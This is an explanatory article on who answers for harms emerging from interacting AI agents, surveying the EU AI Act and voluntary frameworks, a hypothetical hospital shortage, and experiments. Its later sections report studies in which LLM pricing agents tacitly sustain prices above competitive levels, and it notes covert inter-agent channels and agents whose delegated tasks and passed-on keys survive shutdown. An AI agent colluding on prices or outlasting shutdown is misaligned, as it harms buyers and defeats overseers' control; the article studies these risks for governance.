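# Accountability for emergent behaviour in open networks of AI agents

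## Open agent networks and the meanings of responsibility

Accountability for emergent behaviour in open networks of AI agents is the problem of who must answer for an outcome that many AI systems produced together and nobody chose. An AI agent is an AI system that plans, acts through software tools and adjusts to the results with limited human direction. Companies already use agents to process claims, answer customers and negotiate with suppliers, and as their customers and suppliers do the same, the agents start to deal with one another. Most rules for AI agents place duties on an identifiable organisation, usually the deployer, which puts the agent to use under its own authority, or the provider, which develops the model or system and supplies it under its own name (the EU's AI Act defines both more narrowly). These rules work best when a harm can be traced to one organisation's system,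 and are harder to apply when every system did roughly what its owner wanted and the harm came from the combination.

### Agents and what they do together

Most of today's agents pair a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, with software that lets the model act. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the result as a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts, observes what happened and starts again. They wrote the paper at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, for the country's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. A purchasing agent might check the stockroom, place an order, read the supplier's refusal and try another supplier. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Each pass through the loop starts from the results of the previous one, which may include the work of other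 agents.

Two or more agents form a multi-agent system once they can affect what each other does or knows. They can do this directly, through messages or calls from one program to another, or indirectly, through a file that both read and write or through a market price. Two agents that have never exchanged messages belong to the same system if one reacts to a price that the other has moved.

An emergent outcome results from interaction between agents, but no agent would produce it alone and no principal specified it. In a traffic jam, for example, every driver brakes sensibly and the road still comes to a halt. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that combining safe AI agents does not guarantee a safe system.

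Much of what goes wrong among agents is simply one agent's mistake spreading to others. An agent passes on a wrong figure, the next agent accepts it, and the damage grows with every handover. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a pipeline in which one agent planned, another executed and another criticised. A flawed initial plan was the strongest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. Even if the harm from such an error is widespread, an investigator can trace it back to the bad plan and ask whose agent wrote it. When the outcome is emergent, there is no decisive step to find, because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation.

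The distinction is less clear in real incidents, where a whole group of agents can come to treat one agent's invention as fact. It also narrows the subject considerably. Reid and colleagues concede that many of the failures they catalogue, though not all, propagate or amplify the failures of single agents, and they sometimes describe cascades as "emerging" too. In the stricter sense used here, a cascade is not emergent, however far it spreads. There is still a faulty agent to investigate, which gives a rule that looks for a responsible deployer at least a starting point.

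### Three tiers of common governance

How much anyone can do about an interaction between agents depends on which rules bind them both. Reid and colleagues therefore sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance between any two agents that meet.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent in the system. An example is a company's internal IT help desk, where one agent sorts the tickets and others resolve them. The company can log, test and stop all of the agents, and it trusts them because it knows where they came from.

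In federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. The participants may write the rules themselves, or a mediator such as an online marketplace may set them as terms of entry. Each organisation controls only its own agents, and trust depends on the shared framework, which can require common message formats and joint testing and allow a member to be suspended.

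In open environments, no central authority binds everyone. An agent may be unable to find out who its counterparty works for, whether that counterparty is hostile, or even whether it is an agent. Some participants may voluntarily adopt shared standards, for instance for digital identity, but these apply only to those who adopt them. Reid and colleagues call the resulting patchwork polycentric governance.

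A system's tier depends on whom its agents deal with, and a company can misjudge it. A customer-service agent is in the federated tier if it deals with logged-in customers who have accepted the terms of use and can be relied on to follow them, but in the open tier if it answers anonymous queries. If a customer uses a personal agent without telling the company, a system that the company thought was entirely in-house now includes an agent it does not govern.

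In an open environment, each organisation still governs its own agents and is still subject to ordinary law. But no body has the authority to make rules for the interaction as a whole, so none can issue identities to all agents or order all of them to stop.

Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies and found that, as of mid-2026, organisations rarely connected agents to one another by design and tightly restricted their public-facing agents. Consumers have given agents more freedom. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in January 2026, lets people set up agents that check in to flights and navigate customer-service systems on the open web. In the same month, Mastercard began letting some Australian cardholders authorise agents to complete purchases. The open tier therefore exists, but Reid and colleagues acknowledge that much of what they write about large, long-lived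 agent populations in it explores what could happen.

### Four ways of being responsible

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least four things, and people who disagree about the answer are often answering different questions. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) separate these meanings with a scheme adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility concerns what made an event happen. Under Porter and colleagues' broad definition, an actor is a cause if its contribution was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. It need not be the only cause or the most important one. Both an AI system and a storm can be causally responsible in this sense.

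Moral responsibility concerns whether an outcome can be attributed to someone and whether they deserve blame or praise for it. Besides causing the outcome, the person must have acted voluntarily and been able to foresee the consequences. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a duty or of a standard of care that others could reasonably expect. Porter and colleagues take the common view that present AI systems cannot be morally responsible because they lack properties such as consciousness or the capacity to act for reasons of their own.

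Legal liability concerns who must pay compensation or bear a penalty, and its conditions vary by branch of law. In negligence, the main route to liability in common-law countries, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the harm. Strict liability for defective products does not require all of these elements, nor does an employer's vicarious liability for what an employee did. According to *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, vicarious responsibility does not require a causal contribution from the party who bears it.

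Role responsibility, the remaining sense, is the one that can apply to the future. It covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI as framing this sense as the question of whose duty it was, or is, to do something about a problem. A regulator who requires a company to monitor its agents creates a role responsibility before anything has gone wrong. Porter and colleagues add that it is fair to impose such a duty only if it is clear, suits the context, does not clash with the holder's other duties and is feasible. Feasibility needs particular attention in an open network, where a deployer may have a duty to prevent something it cannot see.

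These senses of responsibility often apply to different parties. After a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver received a criminal sentence for endangerment. Uber settled with the family out of court, and prosecutors said the company was not criminally liable. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent, but they object that she alone carried liability for an accident to which earlier failures, including weak risk controls in the vehicle, had also contributed.

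Harm does not always mean that somebody is at fault. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics holds that responsibility and liability for decisions based on AI should "always ultimately be attributable" to people according to their role. Porter and colleagues reject the "always". They argue that a harm can occur without any role-holder having done something wrong, and emergent behaviour is one of their two examples. On another view they report, people who knowingly took the risk of deploying such a system remain answerable for what follows, and whether they are to blame depends on whether they showed proper regard for those who bore the risk.

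### Accountability and three tests for it

Accountability overlaps with all of these senses but is not identical to any of them. The word has also been used imprecisely. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) mentions a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that identified 113 distinct conceptions of accountability.

A usable definition of accountability comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens treats it as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional tribunal. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later text, keeps the same steps.

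Scholars have argued over whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, since reporting and debate might seem enough. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. The sanction can be something other than a fine and can come from outside the forum. For example, an ombudsman often has no power to punish anyone, but a critical report can prompt a parliament with that power to act. Transparency alone is also insufficient. A company that published a complete log of its agents' actions would provide useful evidence, but it would not be accountable if nobody had the right to question it about them.

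Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, so applying the definition to software takes some care. Cranefield and Oren think it can be done. They find much the same phases of information, debate and judgement in conceptions of accountability from several fields, and ask what an agent would have to be able to do to take part. They offer a research agenda but no working system.

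Turned around, the definition yields three tests for anything that someone might propose to hold accountable, be it an agent, a company or an entire network:

1. Can a forum identify it?
2. Can it explain its conduct, or change it?
3. Can it bear consequences?

Accountability is a relation between two parties, so a forum has to be able to identify whom to summon. Bovens describes how hard this is even inside a large organisation, where so many people handle a decision that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. He calls this the problem of many hands and lists four ways around it. A forum can hold to account the organisation itself, its head, any member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to what that individual did. The first three presuppose a legal entity, a head or a list of members, and an open network has none of these. The fourth would not need an organisation,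 but somebody would have to work out what each participant contributed.

The test of conduct is looser than Bovens's requirement of explanation and justification because it accepts change as an alternative. One purpose of holding anyone to account is that they do better next time, and something that cannot give reasons may still be open to correction. The remedies that Cranefield and Oren collect from work on public services include a guarantee that the failure will not recur, as well as putting the original failure right, compensating those it harmed and punishing those responsible.

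Those remedies also show what the test of consequences involves. An actor needs assets to pay compensation. For a penalty to work, the actor must have something it would mind losing and still be around when the penalty arrives.

A haulage company passes all three tests. A traffic jam passes at most the first, because it can be identified from the air but has no reasons to give and nothing to lose. The highway authority could redesign the junction, but a forum would then be holding the authority to account, not the jam. The tests also cover only the party being held to account, and even a unit that passes all three is accountable to nobody until some forum has the right to call it to account.

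### The hospital example

In a hypothetical case, a supplier holds 100 units of a medical product. It sells first to four firms, each of which buys through its own purchasing agent, and last to a hospital that needs 20 units. Normally each agent orders 10 units, which leaves 60 for the hospital.

The agents also watch a public feed, and when it signals scarcity, each agent raises its order from 10 units to 30. The orders feed into the signal, so one agent's larger order can prompt the next agent to order more. Reid and colleagues describe the same kind of link in general terms for open environments, with many agents acting independently on a market signal and each action becoming part of the signal that the next agent reads.

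What the hospital receives depends on how many of the four agents raise their orders.

| Agents that raise their order | Units the firms order | Units left over | Units the hospital receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 120 | 0 | 0 |

If all four raise their orders, the firms ask for 20 units more than the supplier has. The firms have no agreement with one another, and their agents exchange no messages. Every agent stays within its instructions in every row of the table, and none of those instructions mentions the hospital.

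## What deployer-based rules require and assume

None of the four purchasing agents in the hospital example broke its instructions, so any complaint the hospital has must be about what the firms and their software vendors had to do before anyone switched the agents on. These duties are role responsibilities, while compensation after a harm falls mostly under other branches of law.

Four frameworks show the range of such duties. Only the EU's AI Act is binding. The other three are voluntary: the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), UC Berkeley's extension of it for agents, and Singapore's framework for agentic AI.

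### The AI Act's roles and duties

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has no category for agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, consider this deliberate. The legislature defined an "AI system" by what it does so that the definition would outlast any particular design, and agents meet every element of that definition. When an agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, the Act regulates both the model and the system around it, and different companies may have duties for each.

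Under Article 3 of the Act, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity.

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that this division no longer holds when a deployer takes a freely available model, wraps it in software that lets it act and connects it to a live database. But the Act covers that case better than they acknowledge, because a firm that builds such an agent and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer, and has the duties of both.

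The exception for personal use is a bigger gap in open networks, where many agents work for consumers. Someone whose personal agent checks them in for flights is the agent's principal but has no deployer duties under the Act. The company that sold the agent is still its provider. If the owner assembled the agent from open-source software such as OpenClaw, the agent may have no provider with duties either, because the Act largely exempts free and open-source systems that are not high-risk.

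Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. It can be a product, or a product's safety component, covered by certain EU safety laws, or its intended use can fall in one of eight listed areas, which include education and the administration of justice.

Intended use is a difficult test to apply to an agent that can do almost anything on a computer. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the rest of that material showed that such uses were feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

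The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, design it so that people can oversee it, and make it suitably accurate, robust and secure. Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer with reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. Deployers must also report serious incidents.

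Under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Where a change of purpose made the system high-risk, amendments that the EU adopted in 2026 require the original provider to help the new one. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the original provider has to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. For companies that supply tools and components, the Act relies mainly on contracts.

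The high-risk duties do not apply yet. In June 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Article 15 comes closest to addressing interaction between agents. It requires high-risk systems to withstand errors and faults, "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems". This protects the system from its surroundings. Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to consider the foreseeable risks a system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, but only one system at a time.

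A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models goes further. Providers of the most capable models who follow it are presumed to comply with the Act. They must evaluate a model both on its answers to single questions and as part of an agent that uses tools and pursues a goal over time. They must also consider sources of risk that include, in the summary by Gardhouse and colleagues, "coordination failures or collusion with other AI systems". Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, welcome the code as the first governance framework to acknowledge that interaction between agents has risks of its own.

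The code gives this task to the model's developer, who is far removed from the markets where the agents interact. It also covers only systemic risks, which stem from the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Many harms from interactions between agents could fall below that threshold.

### Three voluntary frameworks

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) lists the framework's four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under these, an organisation assigns internal responsibility for AI, describes each system and its context, tests the system and acts on the results. Although the framework is voluntary, following it can have legal effects. For example, Colorado's original AI Act, which the state replaced in 2026, accepted adherence to the framework as a basis for a defence.

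The NIST framework has no separate category for agents, as Osmond and Jego point out, so it has no specific provisions for agents of different organisations. Organisations that follow it are still expected to manage risks from third-party software and data. Repeated tests under realistic conditions can expose many failures even if they cannot cover every path, so Osmond and Jego go too far when they object that the framework cannot rely on testing if a system works out its steps as it goes. NIST is revising the framework, and outside groups have proposed a version for agents.

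In February 2026, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published one extension for agents, the Agentic AI Profile, by Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues. The profile sorts agents into six levels of autonomy, from direct human control to full autonomy with the user as an observer. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the profile gives separate tasks to model developers, vendors, corporate buyers and end users.

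The profile also covers interactions between agents. In PPC Land's paraphrase, "an agent assessed as safe in isolation may contribute to harmful systemic outcomes". Madkour and colleagues therefore want organisations to test agents together. They also recommend limiting what agents can tell one another, to prevent covert channels, and designing rewards so that agents do not learn to sabotage their rivals. This is sensible advice for someone who designs both sides of an interaction, but a firm whose agent meets someone else's agent can set the rewards only for its own. Madkour and colleagues acknowledge that complex behaviour across several systems makes it harder to attribute actions and liability.

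Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January 2026. Version 1.5, from May, incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is the most explicit of the four on agents that belong to different organisations. In one example, which is close to the hospital case, pricing agents of different firms could watch each other's prices and settle on higher ones, although nobody told them to collude. IMDA warns of emergent behaviours "that cannot be predicted from testing each agent individually". It adds that prediction and testing become harder when agents cross organisational boundaries, especially if a firm cannot see inside the other systems.

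IMDA says the "organisations that deploy agents and the humans who oversee them remain accountable". Within a company, it wants each agent to have its own identity, tied to a user, a department or a supervising agent. When outside parties are involved, it advises companies to settle obligations by contract, ask for disclosure and security features, and restrict or reconsider the deployment if these are missing.

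The outside parties IMDA has in mind are model developers, agent vendors and hosts of external tools. A deployer chooses these companies, pays many of them and can switch to others. It has no such leverage over a competitor's pricing agent and could not easily gain it by contract, because competition authorities would scrutinise any agreement between rivals about how their agents set prices.

### Four shared premises

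The frameworks differ in legal force and in how much attention they pay to agents. Underneath, they share four premises:

1. Every agent has a deployer who can be found.
2. Each system has a boundary stable enough to assess in advance.
3. The deployer can foresee and influence the outcome.
4. If every deployer meets its duties, the joint result is acceptable.

Some of the assumptions behind deployer-based rules are explicit. Others follow from the duties themselves. For instance, an instruction to monitor an agent makes little sense unless monitoring gives someone a chance to prevent harm. The drafters express doubts in several places.

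| Premise | AI Act and its code of practice | NIST framework | Berkeley profile | Singapore framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deployer who can be found | Implies it, but exempts personal use | Implies it | Qualifies it: attribution is difficult | States it, but notes gaps in identity systems |
| A stable boundary | Implies it by classifying systems according to intended use | Implies it by relying on tests | Qualifies it: an agent's scope can grow | Qualifies it: tests before launch are only a baseline |
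| Foresight and influence | Implies it, with duties to share information | Implies it | Qualifies it: agents can outrun their overseers | Qualifies it where agents cross organisational boundaries |
| An acceptable joint result | The Act implies it; the code qualifies it | Implies it | Qualifies it: safe agents can do harm together | Qualifies it: separate tests miss emergent behaviour |

The 2026 frameworks contain most of the qualifications, so their drafters almost certainly knew about the problem. But the qualifications appear mainly in the descriptions of risk. The recommendations still assign the work to the individual organisation, which has to test more, monitor more and write better contracts.

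A defender of these frameworks could object to the premise that the joint result will be acceptable. No regulator promises that compliance will prevent all harm. IMDA acknowledges that some risk always remains, and asks each organisation to decide whether the remaining risk of its own deployment is tolerable. That is reasonable when the organisation or its customers would suffer the consequences. In the hospital example, however, four firms could each judge the remaining risk of one purchasing agent to be tiny, and nobody would have combined the four judgements or consulted the hospital.

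### Where one organisation governs every agent

All four premises are much more likely to hold under singular governance, where one organisation governs all the agents and can test them together and change them if it dislikes the result. Reid and colleagues limited their 2025 guidance to this setting.

In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, a business-automation company, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the safest 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

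City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, wanted to know whether its internal agents would leak data between departments. The consultancy Knovel Engineering set up tests with seven user accounts and four areas of the business. Testers logged in with restricted accounts and asked increasingly indirect questions about information they were not authorised to see, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue. They then compared the answers with those given to authorised users.

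These are the companies' own accounts, and they are better evidence that organisations can put the guidance into practice than of how much harm it prevents. Still, the hospital example shows the advantage of common control. If one corporate group owned all four firms, it could run the four agents on the same feed before launch, find that they ordered 120 units from a supplier with 100, and cap the total. The over-ordering would still be emergent, but the group would have the means to discover it and the authority to stop it.

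### A boundary that moves

Assessing a system in advance requires knowing what is part of it. Gardhouse and colleagues call the AI Act's approach artifact-centric because it regulates models and systems as separate technical objects and assumes that each has identifiable risks that belong to particular actors. But an agent's risks depend heavily on the tools it can reach, the permissions it holds and the environment it works in. If a firm gives its scheduling agent access to the company bank account, the agent becomes far more dangerous, even if its model and official purpose stay the same. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that in cases like this the legal duties do not increase with the risk.

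California and New York have avoided part of this difficulty by basing heavier duties on the developer's characteristics. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that those laws apply only to large developers, so they may not cover a small company with a very capable agent.

The AI Act does allow for systems to change. It defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues examine when a shift in a running agent's behaviour goes beyond expected adaptation and becomes such a modification. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. They argue that the provider's first task is to compile an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected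 systems and affected people.

The inventory answers much of the criticism well because it records what an agent can access or affect instead of how the agent is labelled. Its weakness is that someone must be able to compile it, and an agent that finds its own tools or subcontracts part of a task at runtime adds entries that no one has assessed. Many of the tools come from companies that are neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, which Gardhouse and colleagues regard as perhaps the hardest part of the problem of many hands.

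Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* makes the same point about permissions in its critique of the Berkeley profile. It notes that Madkour and colleagues recognise that an agent's scope can expand and contract with its objectives, yet the controls they recommend, such as autonomy levels and role-based permissions, presuppose that someone can fix the scope beforehand. Shutting down an agent also does not cancel the tasks it has already delegated or revoke the access keys it has passed on.

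The critic, who recommends a rival catalogue of 48 controls, prefers checking each action as it happens. Software would compare each planned action with a list of approved actions and block any that did not match. The critic somewhat overstates the contrast with the profile, which according to PPC Land also calls for checks on an agent's plan before execution. But the basic idea is sound, because if the firm checks every action, it matters less that the agent chose the action only seconds earlier.

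Another option is to limit where an agent can operate. The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, uses software from many vendors with agents built in. Each vendor has tested its agents on its own platform, but perhaps not on others, so by default MSD confines each vendor's agents to that vendor's platform. This restores a boundary that somebody can assess, but gives up much of what an open network offers.

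Checks and confinement deal with an agent that reaches further than expected, but they do little when the agent stays the same and the world around it changes. Suppose a vendor tests one purchasing agent in a simulated market where the other three firms order 10 units each. When the feed signals scarcity, the agent raises its order to 30. The firms buy 60 units between them and the hospital receives its 20, so the agent passes the test. A few months later, two of the other firms install agents that react in the same way. The next time the feed signals scarcity, the tested agent again orders 30 units, but the firms now buy all 100 units between them and the hospital gets nothing.

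The tested agent has the same tools, permissions and supplier as before. An inventory of its connections would list the supplier and the feed, but not the two new agents, which it never contacts. The order for 30 units would pass a check on each action, because the firm's instructions permit it. The vendor's original assessment was correct at the time, but it became obsolete because of two purchases that neither the vendor nor its customer had any right to know about.

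Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that settings with many agents require information about the whole ecosystem, which no single actor can obtain. As a start, they suggest that the EU's AI Office or another central body pool the information authorities already collect under the AI Act. That body would learn more about models and high-risk systems, but little about ordinary purchasing agents, which mostly fall into neither class.

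### The hospital example under the AI Act

Suppose the four firms, the supplier and the hospital are all in the EU, and it is late 2028, so the high-risk duties apply. Each firm is a deployer because it uses its agent for business and under its own authority. The companies that sold the agents are providers.

Whether an agent is high-risk depends on the purpose its vendor sells it for. A program intended only for ordering stock is probably not high-risk, because none of the eight listed areas covers that use. If a firm instead uses a general-purpose agent for purchasing, the Commission's draft guidelines could make that agent high-risk, unless its provider has consistently excluded high-risk uses. The firm's duties over an order for medical products would then depend on what else the agent could do.

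| Party | Role under the Act | Duties if the agents are not high-risk | Further duties if they are high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor of an agent | Provider | Make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system | Manage risks, design for human oversight, ensure robustness |
| Each of the four firms | Deployer | None that concern the size of an order | Follow instructions, oversee and monitor the agent, keep logs, report serious incidents |
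| Operator of the public feed | Probably none | None | Whatever a contract with a vendor requires |
| Supplier of the product | None | None | None |
| Hospital | None | None | None |

A vendor has duties towards its customers, and both vendors and firms answer to the authorities. The hospital appears in the table only as a party without duties, and no other party listed has to consult or warn it. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act gives citizens no private right to sue, although other EU law may. The hospital could complain to a national market surveillance authority, but it would have to point to an infringement.

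Even if the agents are assumed to be high-risk, an infringement is hard to find. The firms followed the vendors' instructions. The person overseeing each agent saw an order for 30 units during an apparent shortage, which looks like prudent stock-keeping. The logs are complete, and each records a successful purchase.

The duty to report serious incidents helps a little more. The Act's definition covers incidents that lead even indirectly to death or serious harm to health, so if the shortage seriously harmed a patient, a firm that discovered the link would have to report it. However, the firms do not know about the patient, and nobody at the hospital knows that agents were involved. An authority that suspected a connection could request the logs of all four firms and compare them. This would help it to reconstruct the shortage, provided that it asked before the firms deleted the logs.

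If the agents all ran on the same advanced model, the code of practice would require its developer to consider coordination failures. But twenty missing units at one hospital would be far below the code's threshold for systemic risk.

Whether a vendor could find this risk by testing depends on how many vendors there are. If one company sold the same high-risk agent to all four firms, it would have to look for foreseeable risks to health, and it could run four copies on one feed and see their combined orders exceed the supplier's stock. If each firm used a different vendor, each vendor would have to guess how its three competitors' agents respond to the feed, and the Act does not oblige the competitors to tell it.

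## What agents have been observed to do together

The hospital's shortage is invented, and real agents might behave better. The strongest evidence against the premise that the joint result will be acceptable would be a case where several deployers' agents together caused real harm, although no deployer had done anything wrong.

In each case, we need to check whether the outcome was emergent or a single agent's fault that spread, and whether the agents belonged to one deployer or many. If there was only one deployer, a regulator knows whom to contact, however strange the collective behaviour was.

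### Conventions and roles that nobody assigned

Some experiments use a task so simple that little besides interaction can explain the result. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes an experiment in which agents played a naming game. Software repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose a "name", which was a single letter, from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see its last five rounds, but its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a population. Most populations had 24 agents, all running the same model, and the researchers tried four models.

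With three of the models, whole populations settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. The least advanced model, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

Agreeing on a letter harms nobody, but the agents' first choices did not explain which letter a population settled on. When the list contained only Q and M, agents with an empty memory picked each about equally often. Llama 3.1, for example, chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 first moves. The populations nevertheless favoured one letter over the other. Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers have to test for bias in groups as well as in individual agents.

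They also traced where the bias came from. A Llama 3.1 agent that had failed first with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, but one that had failed first with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. By the third round, this and similar asymmetries had shifted choices towards M, and each successful match reinforced the shift. The bias was therefore present in the single agent, but only in how it responded to certain histories. A tester who supplied those histories could have found it without assembling a population. In an open network, though, it is hard to see how a tester would know which histories to supply.

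In a further test, the researchers added agents that always used the rival letter. The share of such agents needed to switch the rest to that letter ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. At the low end, one deployer with a few such agents could change what all the other agents do. But every population ran on a single model, and Ashery and colleagues leave mixed populations to future work.

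Agents can also settle into different roles. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) asked groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents to each propose a whole number so that the ten numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and did not know the group's size. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too low" by adding 5, the total rises by 50 and probably overshoots, so a group does better if some agents change their numbers and others don't.

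Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. One contained only the rules, another gave each agent an invented personality, and the last added advice to think about what other agents might do. To test whether a group was more than a collection of individuals, he used several measures, including this one:

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next)

V is the group's total error, Xₖ is agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If S is positive, the group's error predicts its next value better than the individual guesses do when their separate contributions are added up.

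Pooled across groups, the measure was clearly above zero, but only about 3.5% of individual runs passed the 5% significance threshold, which is no more than chance would produce. The evidence therefore applies only to the groups in aggregate. Agents with personalities differed more consistently from one another, and those with the extra advice differed most and also coordinated better, but the success rate did not differ significantly between the three conditions. The roles were emergent but served the principal's goal, and Riedl tested only this one task.

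### Prices above the competitive level

In pricing experiments, each agent acts for a different firm, as in the hospital example, and the result would cost real buyers money. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents sell competing products for 300 periods in each of 42 runs. In each period, both agents saw past prices and their own sales and profits, then set a new price. They could not exchange messages, and nobody told them that the competitor was a computer.

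The researchers compared the results with the competitive price, at which neither firm could gain by changing its own price alone, and the monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would charge. In half the runs, the instructions stressed long-run profit. In the other half, they also pointed out that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level under both sets of instructions, but they were much higher under the first set, and profits there came close to those of a monopoly. Fish and colleagues found that the results held with GPT-5.2, a far more capable model.

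This is about as direct a counterexample as a simulation can provide. Each firm asked only for long-run profit, which is what firms normally want. An auditor reading either set of instructions would find no request to collude.

Real markets are more varied. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran similar markets with agents based on the open-source model DeepSeek-R1, changing one thing at a time. A "patient" agent had instructions to maximise profit over a long period, while a "short-sighted" one mainly pursued immediate profit.

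| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| A patient agent and an older type of learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Two patient agents, one on a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
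| Five patient agents | 3% |

Keppo and colleagues use a simple model to explain why patience matters. Suppose both sellers charge a high price until one undercuts, after which both charge the competitive price for good. Let C be a seller's profit per period while the high price lasts, D its profit in the one period when it undercuts, and N its profit at the competitive price. If the seller values next period's profit at δ times this period's, keeping the price high pays when

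C / (1 − δ) ≥ D + δN / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

If C is 10, D is 15 and N is 8, the threshold is 5/7, or about 0.71. Both sellers have to be above it, so one short-sighted seller is enough to end the arrangement. A seller with poor data also weakens the arrangement, since it cannot punish a price cut it does not notice.

This is fairly good news for open networks, where agents have many different owners. But the effect depends on how the agents differ. A difference in model size barely lowered prices, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Fish and colleagues report that their result holds when firms use different pricing agents, so findings differ somewhat on how fragile these high prices are.

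A high price might not be emergent if each agent would have made the same mistake without a rival. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test for this by copying a running market and forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price. They then compare how its rival behaves in the two versions, because a rival in a cartel would punish the cut.

Of nine models that researchers prompted to set prices, only GPT-5.2 fully matched a rival's 10% price cut. A firm interested only in current profit would have followed about a third of the way. GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Some other models set high prices for poor reasons. When the researchers multiplied the currency unit by ten, which makes no economic difference, most of the open-weight models they tried changed their prices relative to the competitive benchmark. Two agents that misread the currency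 can keep prices high, but their vendors could find that fault by testing each agent alone.

Tran and Yu trained a small model against a rival that kept undercutting it, and the model usually learned to copy the rival's last price. They then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. In seven of nine training runs, the pair kept prices at least halfway from the competitive to the monopoly level, and in four of those seven it also made a 10% price cut unprofitable. Tran and Yu had not trained the agents to run a cartel, and competing firms could create the same situation by buying the same agent. Agents trained against a different rival earned similar profits together without punishing price cuts, so a regulator could not distinguish the two kinds of agent by their prices alone.

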